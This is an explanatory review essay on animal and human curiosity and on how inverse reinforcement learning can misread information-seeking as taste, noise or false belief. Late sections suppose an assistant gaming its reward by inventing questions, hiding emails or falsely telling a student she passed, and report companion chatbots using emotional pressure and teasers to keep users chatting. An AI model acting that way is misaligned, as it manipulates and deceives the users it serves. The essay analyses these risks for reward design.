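The pigeons' choices fit a simpler explanation, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. A signal that regularly comes before food becomes attractive in itself, so animals choose the option that produces it. If the signal for food attracts them more than the signal for no food puts them off, they will seem to want information when they only want good news. In most species, the good-news signal does influence choice more. But this explanation works less well for the starlings that had no good-news signal, and according to the review, animals might both like good news and dislike uncertainty.

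Species also differ in how much reward they will give up for information. Pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option even when it yields a fifth as much reward, while rats stop choosing it when it greatly reduces their reward. The original foraging model could not explain the rats' behavior, but researchers have since extended it to account for differences between species.

Mice will accept slightly less water to find out in advance whether they will get any. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) reports on a study in which thirsty mice could poke their noses into either of two ports, which were equally likely to give water. The smells at only one port indicated whether water was coming. The mice chose that port 78% of the time, and still preferred it when it delivered up to 4 to 6 microlitres less water than the other.

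The news may have had a small practical use for the mice, by sparing them some pointless licking when the spout was dry. At the informative port, they waited for the smell before licking, while at the other port they started licking immediately. Psychologists have made a similar argument about other animals, which can use early news to get ready to eat. Such small benefits could plausibly explain a small sacrifice of water, but they could hardly explain a loss of 60% of a starling's food.

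*Do goldfish like to be informed?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary learning is enough to produce a preference for early news. Goldfish can learn which signals come before food, so they should have this preference too if conditioned reinforcement explains it. Eight goldfish chose between two sides of a tank. After 5 seconds, each side gave food half the time, but only one showed a coloured circle that revealed the outcome in advance.

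Each fish made more than 500 choices over 30 days, and as a group they developed no preference. They stayed near the feeder when food was coming and swam away when it was not, so they had learned what at least some of the circles meant. When they could choose between the circles, they picked the no-food circle only 17% of the time. But they were indifferent between a circle that meant food and one that meant a 50% chance of food. The circle that meant food may never have become especially attractive to them, so conditioned reinforcement could still explain the preference in other species.

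The goldfish may also fit the foraging argument. They belong to the carp family, which mostly feeds by suction and scavenging, so they may have few chases to abandon. Ajuwon and colleagues offer this only as a possibility that needs testing in the wild. The fish were also bred in captivity. Their wait was 5 seconds, half as long as in the rat and bird experiments, and a longer wait might have produced a preference.

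### Can the theory be wrong?

Researchers can easily think of a use for almost any kind of curiosity after seeing it. If goldfish had wanted early news, a researcher could have said that this desire helps them find food. A rule-of-thumb theory becomes testable when researchers use it to specify in advance which information an animal should want.

In 2026, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues formalised several theories of why useless information attracts people and animals. In each theory, the value an animal places on information is an estimate of how much such information helps with a basic problem in natural environments. The researchers found that the preferences of humans and animals suit these problems very well, and serve the goals proposed by several theories at once. Combining the values from different theories improved performance across varied environments. They conclude that organisms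 may value information because it helps them in many ways.

This makes the general idea more plausible, because a desire with several uses does not depend on any one of them, such as saving a predator time on hopeless chases. But if the same preference serves several purposes, it is hard to tell which of them it evolved for, if any. The researchers therefore also derived new kinds of information whose value differs from theory to theory. Experiments that offered these to people and animals could show which theory best predicts their choices.

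Some existing results do not fully fit the idea. In online coin lotteries run by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, people paid even for a message that told them only what they already knew. A rule of thumb for finding useful information would have to be very crude to make people pay for that message, unless they wanted it for some other reason.

Comparing ages and species could provide further tests. In their review, Ajuwon and colleagues suggest that if curiosity builds up knowledge for later life, young animals should want early news more than old ones. If they don't, that explanation would look weaker. The researchers also propose studying cuttlefish, whose ancestors separated from those of vertebrates about 500 million years ago. If cuttlefish want early news too, the desire probably evolved more than once, which would be a sign that it is useful.

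### Does curiosity fall when answers are harder to get?

A rule of thumb for finding useful information might take into account the time and effort needed to get it. Liquin (2026), *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, tested whether people are less curious about answers that take more work, in three experiments with 419 people. In the first, students rated their curiosity about trivia questions from 1 to 7, knowing they would have to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see the answer. The average rating was 3.53 for answers that took 15 presses and 3.56 for those that took 60.

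In the second experiment, some people could skip the rest of the key presses after revealing the first letter of an answer. They chose to see 4.9 out of 10 easy answers and 4.1 out of 10 hard ones. Their curiosity about easy and hard answers again hardly differed (3.49 and 3.43), but it strongly predicted whether they continued. They continued 83% of the time when their curiosity was highest and 5% when it was lowest.

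These results are consistent with the desire being a rule of thumb. A hungry person stays just as hungry when a restaurant turns out to be expensive, though she may decide not to eat there. Similarly, curiosity could reflect only how much an answer is worth, and people could weigh their curiosity against the effort when they decide whether to look.

The third experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. Participants saw an answer only if they could find a hidden word in a grid of letters within 9 seconds. Liquin told them that more than 70% of earlier participants had solved the easy puzzles in time, and fewer than 30% had solved the hard ones. If curiosity were proportional to how much people could expect to learn, it should have been less than half as strong for answers that required solving a hard puzzle. But among those who had to attempt every puzzle, curiosity ratings for the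 two kinds of answers were almost identical (4.18 and 4.17).

Liquin suggests that people imagine what they would learn if they got the answer, and ignore the chance that they won't get it. Such curiosity could still lead people to useful information if they consider their chances of success before they act. Participants who could skip puzzles skipped hard ones more often.

### A policy or a desire?

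A person can follow a rule of thumb on purpose. A doctor might order the same blood test for every new patient because it often reveals something she can treat. Some of the results will be useless, but she still wants them as a means to treating patients. If she learned that the test never changed anyone's treatment, she would stop ordering it.

Evolution could instead have given people a desire for information because the desire usually led to something useful, just as it may have given children a love of sugar. Someone with this desire doesn't have to know that it is useful. She may want the information for its own sake, or for the relief or pleasure it brings. Information is a means to some further gain for her only when she follows a rule of seeking it in order to get that gain.

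Experience could also turn a policy of seeking useful information into a desire for the information itself. A doctor who first ordered a test because it was useful might, after years of interesting results, come to want the result for its own sake. She might also order the test out of habit, without wanting the result.

Dubey and colleagues' findings fit either a policy or a desire. Readers may have expected to benefit from learning about a medically important animal, or signs that the information was useful may have made them curious without any thought of benefit. The lottery experiments fit a desire better because the card players in Melbourne kept buying news that never helped them, though some may not have believed it was useless.

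The starlings with no signal for food are a more striking case, because they preferred the informative key more as they learned how the keys worked. If they had been following a policy for getting more food, experience should have led them away from that key. People in the Horizon Task, by contrast, acted as someone following a policy would, and largely stopped trying the less familiar machine when they could no longer use what they learned.

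## Can observed choices show whether information is an end or a means?

A card player who keeps paying for early news may want the news itself, or she may want the winnings she wrongly expects it to bring. Her purchases could look the same either way. This is a problem for anyone who can observe only her choices, including a value learner, which is a system that infers what people want from what they choose or say. Many such systems use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. Her choices in a single situation cannot settle whether she wants news as an end or a means, but her choices in several situations can come much closer if the learner makes the right assumptions about what she believes.

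### Three models of one buyer

In the Melbourne card lottery, Bennett and colleagues charged only winners for early news, so a price of 3 cents cost a player 1.5 cents on average. Let c be that average cost. Three models of the player give three formulas for how often she buys, all based on the softmax choice rule:

Money only: P(news) = 1/(1 + exp(βc))

Taste for news: P(news) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(v − c)))

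Mistaken planner: P(news) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(q × n × g − c)))

In the money-only model, news is worth nothing to her, and she pays for it only by mistake. In the taste-for-news model, it is worth v cents, whether she enjoys knowing or just wants to stop wondering. The mistaken planner cares only about money, but she thinks there is a probability q that watching the cards will teach her a pattern, which would earn her an extra g cents in each of the n remaining rounds. There is no pattern, so q should be zero.

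### Mistaking a taste for noise

Suppose news is worth 1 cent to the player, and her choice sensitivity β is 2 for each cent of value. The table compares how often she buys news at each price with the predictions of the money-only model, which a learner has fitted to her choices.

| Price | Average cost | Value of news minus cost | How often she buys | Money-only prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
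| Free | 0 cents | 1 cent | 88% | 50% |
| 1 cent | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 73% | 41% |
| 3 cents | 1.5 cents | −0.5 cents | 27% | 24% |
| 5 cents | 2.5 cents | −1.5 cents | 5% | 13% |

A learner that uses the money-only model can adjust only β. If it sees the same number of choices at each price, the β that makes those choices most likely is about 0.76. The learner thus misinterprets a steady taste for news as carelessness about money. It still predicts a 50% chance of choosing news when news is free, because the model treats free news and no news as equally good whatever the value of β.

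The mistake would also affect choices that don't involve news. If the player chose between two sums of money that differed by 1 cent, she would take the larger one 88% of the time, but the learner would predict 68%.

A learner can detect this error quickly if it sees choices at enough different prices. Twenty choices, five at each price, would typically be about 19 times as likely under the taste-for-news model as under the best-fitting money-only model. More than 90% of that evidence comes from the free and 1-cent rounds. A learner that saw only the 3-cent rounds could not detect the error, because the money-only model exactly fits a purchase rate of 27% when β is 0.67.

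Another safeguard is to measure β separately. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends recording how people behave on tasks where the researcher already knows the rewards. If the player first chose between plain sums of money, the learner would find that her β is 2. The money-only model would then predict that she buys news 50%, 27%, 5% and 1% of the time at the four prices, far less often than she does. This works only if she chooses as carefully about news as about money.

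Noise can also help a learner. If the player never made a mistake, she would always buy at the two lower prices and never at the two higher ones. The learner would then know only that news is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 cents to her. Her occasional mistakes show how close each decision was, so the learner can arrive at 1 cent.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove a related result about people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who knows only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero can work out which genre she likes best, but not necessarily by how much. The observer can estimate the strength of her preferences if her choices keep following a softmax rule while her own estimates of how much she likes each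 genre become accurate.

They also point out that the softmax rule describes someone who fails to choose what she values most, not someone who is exploring. The film viewer may be trying a western on purpose, to learn whether she likes westerns. A system learning from her early choices will underrate her judgement if it treats them as mistakes, and will recommend more westerns if it treats them as preferences.

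### A false belief can imitate a taste

Suppose the mistaken planner believes there is a 5% chance that the cards hold a pattern worth 1 cent a round, and she has 20 rounds left. Watching the cards is then worth 0.05 × 20 × 1 = 1 cent to her, the same as to the player who simply likes news. Both therefore buy 88%, 73%, 27% and 5% of the time at the four prices. Adding more prices would not distinguish the two players, because each formula represents the value of news with a single number, which is 1 cent for both.

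They behave differently in the last round, when no later rounds remain in which to use a pattern. The table also includes a player whose initial value for news came half from taste and half from the false belief.

| Price | Taste for news | Half taste, half belief | Mistaken planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 1 cent | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 3 cents | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| 5 cents | 5% | 2% | 1% |

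With 20 rounds to go, a learner can establish only that taste and belief add up to 1 cent, so it should stay uncertain about each. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to language models that play repeated games with a partner. It estimates their preferences alongside other possible causes of their choices, including random lapses, a habit of repeating the last move and a failure to plan ahead. When two explanations can substitute for each other, the preference estimates remain uncertain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) likewise looks for the whole set of rewards that could explain an agent's choices, in problems where the agent decides when to stop gathering evidence.

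*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews how economists and computer scientists have dealt with this ambiguity. A person's choices depend on what she finds rewarding, what she expects her actions to lead to and how much she discounts the future, and many combinations of these produce the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknown numbers in a problem with 10 situations and 2 possible actions, but observing how often she takes each action in each situation supplies only 10.

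Economists often fill the gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. For the card player, this assumption sets q to zero. Under this assumption, if she buys more news than noise can explain, the learner must conclude that she has a taste for news.

Researchers can also assume that they know the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players care only about winning the game when they serve, and inferred the players' beliefs about where to serve. A researcher who assumed that a card player cares only about her winnings would likewise conclude that she buys news because she thinks it is useful. The same purchases would lead one researcher to find a taste for news and another to find a false belief, because they started from different assumptions.

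### Changes that separate the models

A learner can do better by watching what happens when the player's situation changes.

| Change | Money only | Taste for news | Mistaken planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price | She buys less, and never more than half the time | She buys less, but more than half the time while news is worth more than it costs | Same as a taste for news |
| Leave fewer rounds to come | No change | No change | She buys less, and only by mistake in the last round |
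| Tell her the news is useless | No change | No change | She buys less if she believes it |
| Make her wait longer for the result | No change | She buys more if she dislikes waiting in uncertainty | No change, unless she could use the extra time to plan |
| Let her test her belief | No change | No change | She buys less as the evidence builds up |

Changing the price separates noise from the other two explanations, but it doesn't separate a taste for news from a false belief. The number of rounds left is probably the best way to tell those two apart, because an experimenter can vary it and the player can see it, as in the Horizon Task. The test is imperfect because a player with a taste for news may be bored by the last round, and a mistaken planner may keep buying out of habit.

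Paying her for predicting later results from the cards would be more convincing than telling her that the news is useless, because she may not believe what she is told, or may take it as a hint that she should stop buying. If she did no better than chance after many attempts, she would have good reason to give up on the pattern. The Melbourne players had a milder version of this test, and they kept buying although no pattern emerged.

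Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, by watching her act in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes that experimenters choose the environments, for example by building walls in a maze and watching how an agent's route changes.

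*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in simulated mazes with three goals and some lava squares. The learner watched an expert navigate and tried to infer which squares were good or bad. It located all the goals when it could choose the most informative mazes, but not when it saw only one maze or randomly generated ones. A few carefully chosen changes to the card lottery might likewise reveal more than hundreds of extra rounds.

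However, unlike the expert in the maze, the mistaken planner doesn't know what her actions will do, so changing the lottery helps only if it also changes her beliefs. If an experimenter replaced the cards with a new shuffled deck, for instance, the planner might look for a pattern in that one too.

### News that comes with a gamble

Information often comes with something else, and a learner may then credit the wrong one. In *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making*, Matthews, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked people to accept or reject bets on a slot machine with five windows. Each bet had an even chance of winning or losing the stake, which was 50 cents in the first experiment and between 10 and 50 cents in the others. Happy or sad faces appeared in the windows one at a time, and a majority of happy faces meant a win.

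Before deciding whether to accept a bet, participants saw how many windows would show faces that counted towards the result; the others would show random faces. The final result appeared a second after the last window, so the informative windows could only reveal it a few seconds early. Rejecting a bet took just as long as accepting it.

| Informative windows | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
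| Bets accepted, experiment 1 (22 people) | 67% | 64% | 67% | 77% | 83% | 80% |
| Bets accepted, experiment 2 (29 people) | 61% | 53% | 56% | 69% | 79% | 78% |
| Bets accepted, experiment 3 (20 people) | 61% | 58% | 57% | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that the windows settle the result early | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 62.5% | 100% |

The bets were worth nothing on average, so a learner that accounted only for money and risk would infer that people who accepted most of them enjoyed taking risks. Under the softmax rule, the appeal of a bet is proportional to the log odds that a person accepts it. In the third experiment, these log odds were about 3.7 times as large with five informative windows as with none. A learner that observed people only when all five windows were informative would greatly overestimate how much they liked risk. It might then predict that they would accept a gamble whose result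 they would not hear for a year.

The learner could avoid this mistake by recording what people expected to find out. Changing the stake would also help, because someone who enjoys risk should like bigger bets at least as much as small ones. In the second experiment, people accepted 77% of bets at 10 cents but only 61% at 50 cents, so they seem to have been fairly cautious. The informative windows had a similar effect whatever the stake.

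False beliefs about the odds probably do not explain the result. The researchers told participants that every bet was like a fair coin toss. They excluded six people who thought the odds had varied, but including them did not change the pattern. People could still understand the odds and think that following the faces would help them later, so a milder version of the mistaken planner explanation remains possible.

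A learner that included a preference for information could still get the form of that preference wrong. Across the three experiments, people accepted 58% of bets with one informative window and 63% with none, although one window should have made a bet slightly more attractive if people valued every bit of information. The best-fitting model counted only the chance of knowing the result for certain ahead of time. Matthews and colleagues suggest that a partial hint may have given people little except a reason for dread.

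It is also unclear whether the news added something pleasant to the bet or removed something unpleasant from it. Only people who accept a bet have to wait to learn whether they have lost, so early news may have made people more willing to bet by shortening an uncomfortable wait.

### A taste that changes over time

So far the taste for news has been a fixed number. Konaka and Naoki (2023), in *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, let it vary from one choice to the next. In their model, an animal chooses between two options with a softmax rule, and each option is worth:

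Value = expected reward + w × expected information gain

The weight w stands for curiosity. Suppose one option has an expected reward of 0.6, and the other has an expected reward of 0.5 but offers 0.2 more units of information. The animal is indifferent if w is 0.5. If w is higher, it tends to choose the informative option, and if w is negative, it avoids information even when the rewards are equal.

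The researchers see only which option the animal chooses and whether it gets a reward. To infer w, they assume that the animal updates its estimates in a Bayesian way (revising each belief in proportion to the evidence), that it expects the odds of reward to drift, and that its curiosity changes gradually. They then search for the history of beliefs and curiosity that best explains the whole series of choices. The method gave the right answers for simulated animals whose curiosity the researchers had set.

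They applied it to about 390 choices by a rat whose chances of reward changed several times without warning. The rat's estimated curiosity was negative almost throughout, meaning it preferred the option it was surer about. The estimate rose towards zero when the odds changed, as if the rat had noticed the change and become more willing to find out about the new odds.

But a rat that tends to repeat its last choice would look much the same. In the model, choosing an option makes the rat surer about that option and less sure about the other, so repeating a choice usually means picking the less informative option. A learner could easily mistake this habit for a dislike of information unless it accounted for repetition separately, as the study of language models does.

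Another rival explanation is that the level of noise in the rat's choices changes. Konaka and Naoki fitted a model with no curiosity in which β could vary, and found that β dropped when the odds changed. Under this model, the rat was choosing more randomly, not becoming more curious. They also tried a model in which the desire for reward varied, but rejected it as implausible because it implied that a hungry rat sometimes stopped wanting food.

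They acknowledge that any of these models can fit the choices well if one of its parameters is free to change over time, so fit alone cannot show which is right. They ruled out one alternative using what they knew about hungry rats, not the choices themselves. They prefer the curiosity model partly because it can explain why the rat's behaviour changed when it did.

Even if the model is right, we cannot tell from w whether an animal wants information as an end. The formula covers only one choice ahead, so if an animal explored because the results would help it on later trials, w would include that benefit along with any desire for information itself.

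Cogliati Dezza and colleagues tried to separate the two motives by predicting players' choices from both information gain and a calculation of how useful the information was. This gives each motive its own weight. But the calculation measures actual usefulness, so a player who overestimated it would still seem to want information for its own sake.

In one experiment, ten thirsty mice spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 locations, one of which gave water at most once every 90 seconds. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) and *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) both explain the mice's routes with three rewards, each guiding the animal at different times. One leads to the water and another leads home. The researchers call the third exploration, because it keeps a mouse in the maze without taking it to either place.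 A mouse following the exploration reward may be curious about the maze or looking for a second source of water, and its route could be the same in both cases.

Brain recordings can provide an independent check on inferred rewards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of mice exploring an arena without food or water, and compared these rewards with the animals' dopamine levels. The results suggest that behaviour alone can reveal features of the dopamine signal, such as how much it varies. This makes the inferred rewards more likely to reflect something real in the brain, but dopamine also responds to things that animals want only as a means.

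### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Most inverse reinforcement learning attaches rewards to situations and actions, such as reaching the water or winning 20 cents. In these models, information can be valuable only because it leads to other rewards later, so the method can't detect a desire to know something for its own sake. Detecting that desire requires a model with rewards that depend on what the person believes.

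Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, study programs with such a reward. At each step, a program receives:

Total reward = R(situation, action) + ρ(belief)

R is the ordinary reward, and ρ can be larger when the program is more certain or has just learned something. Engineers usually choose the weight on ρ by trial and error. Cooper and Velasquez derive a weight of 1 from active inference, the theory that Konaka and Naoki adapted. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, explain that goals and information can be added directly in this theory because both are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

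A value learner should not assume a fixed weight on information for a person, though one may be convenient for building a program. A coin flip contains 0.69 nats of information. With a weight of 1, learning the result is worth 0.69 cents if the ordinary rewards are in cents, but 69 cents if they are in dollars. The learner has to estimate the weight from what the person gives up for information. Even among the five simulated tasks that Cooper and Velasquez compared, the weight that earned the most reward was 1 in two tasks and 0.5 in the other three.

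In those tasks, programs with the fixed weight generally did at least as well as programs that looked equally far ahead but had no reward for information, because the extra reward partly made up for poor foresight. So a short-sighted person who likes information and a far-sighted person who cares only about results may explore in much the same way. Telling them apart would require a task in which exploring doesn't improve results even in the long run.

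A reward for information can also have no effect on behaviour at all. Rawat and Rust describe a way of changing someone's rewards without changing her choices, which computer scientists call potential-based reward shaping. In its simplest form, without discounting, it gives every situation a score h and changes the reward for each step as follows:

New reward = old reward + h(next situation) − h(current situation)

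If h is minus the player's uncertainty in bits, the extra reward at each step is the information she gains. As in the comparison of early and late news, these rewards add up to the same total whatever she does, provided she is sure to learn the result in the end. A learner that had watched her only in the Melbourne lottery therefore could not tell whether she had this taste for information. That taste would matter in a lottery that never revealed some results, and the learner would have no basis for predicting what she would do there.

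Demand for news may even come from a reward unrelated to information as such. In *Subjective functions* (2025), Gershman proposes that people pursue pleasant surprises, which he measures as the difference between how good their prospects really are and how good they think they are. People who underestimate their prospects should then seek news, because on average it will be better than they expect, and people who overestimate them should avoid it. His example of avoidance is people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

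If Gershman is right, the same person could pay for news of one lottery and refuse free news of another, and no single value of v would describe her choices. Someone could test this by raising or lowering her expectations before offering her the news. The taste-for-news model predicts that this will make no difference, while Gershman's predicts that she will want the news more when she is too pessimistic.

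Researchers can also avoid some of these problems by using ratings instead of choices. In *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation*, Martinez, Binder and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,800 people to rate how interesting they found short videos of simulated objects rolling, falling and colliding. They compared the ratings with several formulas for intrinsic reward, so they did not have to assume anything about how people plan. The best single predictor was how badly a computer program forecast what would happen in the video (a correlation of 0.36), and adding the number of collisions improved the predictions.

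A high rating does not show that someone would pay to watch a video or would want to watch it for its own sake. A learner could ask the card player more directly whether she would still want the news if she were certain that the cards held no pattern. Her answer would help show whether she wants the news for its own sake, which her purchases leave unclear. But the learner would still need to check her answer against what she does, because students' answers to curiosity questionnaires were almost unrelated to how often they chose early news.

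## How should a system that learns human values treat information seeking?

A student has taken an exam and will get her result on Friday. Nothing can change the result, and nothing she does before Friday depends on it. Her digital assistant can get it on Monday for $5. The assistant learns her values from her choices, and because she has paid for early news before, it infers that skipping a four-day wait is worth $8 to her.

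An assistant that treats information only as a means never pays the fee, because the result cannot improve any decision. One that treats information as an end will pay up to $8, so it buys the result. Her reasons for paying for news in the past determine which assistant serves her better.

If she was curious, having the result on Monday really is worth $8 to her. The means-only assistant saves her $5 but leaves her wondering for four days, so she misses a net gain of $3.

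She may have paid only for news she expected to like, and she may think she has failed this exam. Similarly, in Golman and colleagues' face-reading test, fewer people worked to see their score when they expected a bad one. Suppose she would give up $4 not to hear before Friday. The assistant that treats information as an end then spends $5 on news that leaves her another $4 worse off. The means-only assistant makes the right choice, but only by luck. It values all useless news at zero, so if the result were free, it would have no reason to keep it from her.

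Or she may have paid because she thought early results were useful. She may believe she must book a resit by Wednesday, when booking doesn't open until the following week. The means-only assistant is right not to spend her money, while the other spends $5 on early results she would not want if she knew the booking date. Either assistant would help her more by telling her the date.

| Why she paid for news before | Value to her of the result on Monday | Net gain if the assistant never buys | Net gain if it pays up to $8 |
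|---|---|---|---|
| She was curious | $8 | $0 | $3 |
| She likes good news and dreads bad news | −$4 | $0 | −$9 |
| She wrongly thought the news was useful | $0 | $0 | −$5 |

The means-only assistant looks safer here, partly because the fee is high. If the fee were 50 cents, the same assistant would cost a curious student $7.50, and it would repeat the mistake with every score, verdict and election result she waited for.

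### A reward for answers or a penalty for waiting

Even if the assistant knows that the student is curious, it needs a formula for what she wants. Two simple ones fit her purchases equally well:

Reward: $8 for each bit of uncertainty the assistant removes

Penalty: $2 for each day she spends with 1 bit of uncertainty

If she has an even chance of passing, she starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and both formulas value the result on Monday at $8. (The reward has to exclude answers that arrive without the assistant's help, such as Friday's email, or early news would add nothing to the total.)

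The formulas differ when the assistant can influence what she wonders about. On Tuesday it could write, "Someone on your course has dropped out. Do you want to know if it's a friend of yours?" She had not been thinking about this, and now she has up to 1 bit of uncertainty. Under the reward formula, the assistant earns up to $8 by telling her. Ten such messages a day could earn it up to $80, though she might have been happier if it had sent none.

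Under the penalty formula, the same message earns nothing. The assistant loses about 8 cents if she has to wait an hour for the answer, and nothing if the answer comes with the question. The total penalty cannot fall below zero, so the assistant cannot gain by raising a question and then answering it. This is an inference from the two formulas, not an experimental result.

A designer could also repair the reward by subtracting $8 for every bit of uncertainty the assistant creates. The attention model of Golman and colleagues works similarly. In it, drawing a person's attention to a question lowers their utility, and answering the question reverses that loss, apart from any pleasure or pain in the answer. But the part of their formula that measures curiosity covers only the answering step and is never negative, so a designer who copied that part alone would bring back the incentive to invent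 questions.

The penalty has faults too, because it shrinks whenever the student stops wondering, for any reason. The assistant could reduce it by distracting her all week, hiding an email saying the results are ready, or falsely telling her she has passed. The assistant would need separate rules against deception.

A penalty would also spoil detective novels, because people often enjoy not knowing. Golman and colleagues mention readers who ask a friend not to give away an ending. Raising a question can also be good for people. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, people took a short test on each chapter of an article before choosing whether to read that chapter. Those who saw that they had answered only a third of the questions correctly were more likely to read it than people who saw no score. A good tutor might also point out gaps in a student's knowledge, but a designer should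 credit the tutor for what the student learns, not for closing a gap the tutor has just pointed out.

A penalty for waiting is therefore a safer way to describe what the student wants from her exam result, but it does not describe everything people enjoy about finding things out.

### Teasers in headlines, feeds and chatbots

Publishers and app makers already profit from raising questions that people want answered. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* discusses headlines such as "Why You've Never Heard of This Top Travel Destination", where "this" refers to something the reader can learn only by clicking. Writers can also sustain curiosity by revealing information gradually. Golman and colleagues cite a finding by Loewenstein about people who made three wrong guesses at the easternmost US state, which is Alaska. Those who were told after each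 guess that it was wrong were more curious about the answer than those who were told about all three at once.

Withholding information does not always attract more readers. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, analysed 8,977 headline experiments that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. They scored each headline by how concrete its words were, from abstract words like "idea" to tangible ones like "tomato". In about half of the experiments, the headlines were concrete enough that vaguer ones tended to get more clicks. In about 9%, they were so vague that more concrete ones did better. The effects were small. Among the most concrete headlines, the researchers' model predicts that 1.17% of viewers would click on a vaguer headline and 1.06% on a more concrete one.

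Other evidence is less favourable to teasers. In *The effects of an experimental attention economy on the production and consumption of news headlines*, writers paid per click were more likely to leave information out, but their incomplete headlines did not get more clicks. Readers were more likely to click headlines they rated as informative.

Clicks do not show whether readers are better off. In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) measured what readers learned, which is a better indication. She hired 149 freelance writers to summarise research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. Some could earn a bonus if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, and others if a reader clicked to read more. The writers rewarded for clicks left out more of the research but did not include more false statements. Their summaries raised the click rate from 20% to 25%.

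People who clicked received the full research materials and learned more. But among people who could see only the summaries, those who read summaries written for clicks or for sharing scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on a test of what the research had found. Those who read the summaries written for clicks were also more likely to believe that doctors officially recommended acting on the findings, though in four out of five cases doctors did not. Across all readers, the loss of knowledge was small, because the extra clicks made up for much of what the summaries left out. The harm was mainly to the majority who never clicked, and a system that learned only from clicks would not detect it.

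Recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, can now target curiosity directly. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, estimate how curious a person will be about a video from how much it differs from what she has watched, how large a difference she is used to, and how much she has watched on related subjects. For example, someone who has watched many videos about volcanoes may be more curious about a new one than someone who has watched none. The estimates matched how curious people said they were in a survey.

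They then tested the system on 516,201 users of a large Asian video platform. It raised the share of recommendations that people clicked by 2.75 percentage points and viewing time by 0.71 minutes per recommendation, and the platform has adopted it. The system chooses among existing videos and does not write teasers, so it may just help people find things they want to know. But the trial measured clicks, views and viewing time, which would also rise if people watched more videos they later considered a waste of time.

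Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, provide the clearest case of manufactured curiosity. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 goodbye messages to chatbots on six popular apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used emotional pressure to keep the user talking. The sixth, a wellness app, never did. About 16% of the manipulative replies hinted at something the user would miss by leaving.

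The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the bot replied with a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Based on people's ratings of their own feelings, the extra time was linked to curiosity and not to enjoyment. They gave these ratings after the chat, so the evidence about their motives is weaker than the evidence that the second reply made them stay longer.

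People can resist such tactics if they notice them. A later abstract of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports that people who thought the bot was trying to manipulate them were less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity. Companies may also remove teasers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT* page reports that OpenAI has taken steps to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" in the chatbot's answers.

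These studies show that withholding information can hold people's attention and leave some of them knowing less, but not that a value learner would discover this tactic by itself. A system rewarded for each question it resolved would have an incentive to do so, but that is still conjecture.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Changing the price of information, the number of remaining choices or what a person believes can help a system tell whether that person wants information for its own sake or is making a mistake. These tests work only if the system already knows roughly how people turn what they want into what they do.

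Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens when it does not. They split any explanation of behaviour into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. If π stands for what she would do in every possible situation, an explanation fits when:

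p(R) = π

Even a perfect observer can learn only π. For any reward at all, some planner produces exactly that behaviour. The student's purchases, for example, fit all of these explanations:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She always picks the best action |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She always picks the worst action |
| Nothing | She acts the same way whatever she wants |

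All three are absurd, but they make the same predictions at every price and length of wait, so observing her in more situations cannot rule any of them out.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. By this measure, the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, because a program that reproduces the student's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to express any of them. A sensible explanation also has a mirror image in which she wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The two reversals cancel out, so the mirror image predicts the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer.

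The proofs assume a programming language that can express these steps briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strongly each bias affects each decision.

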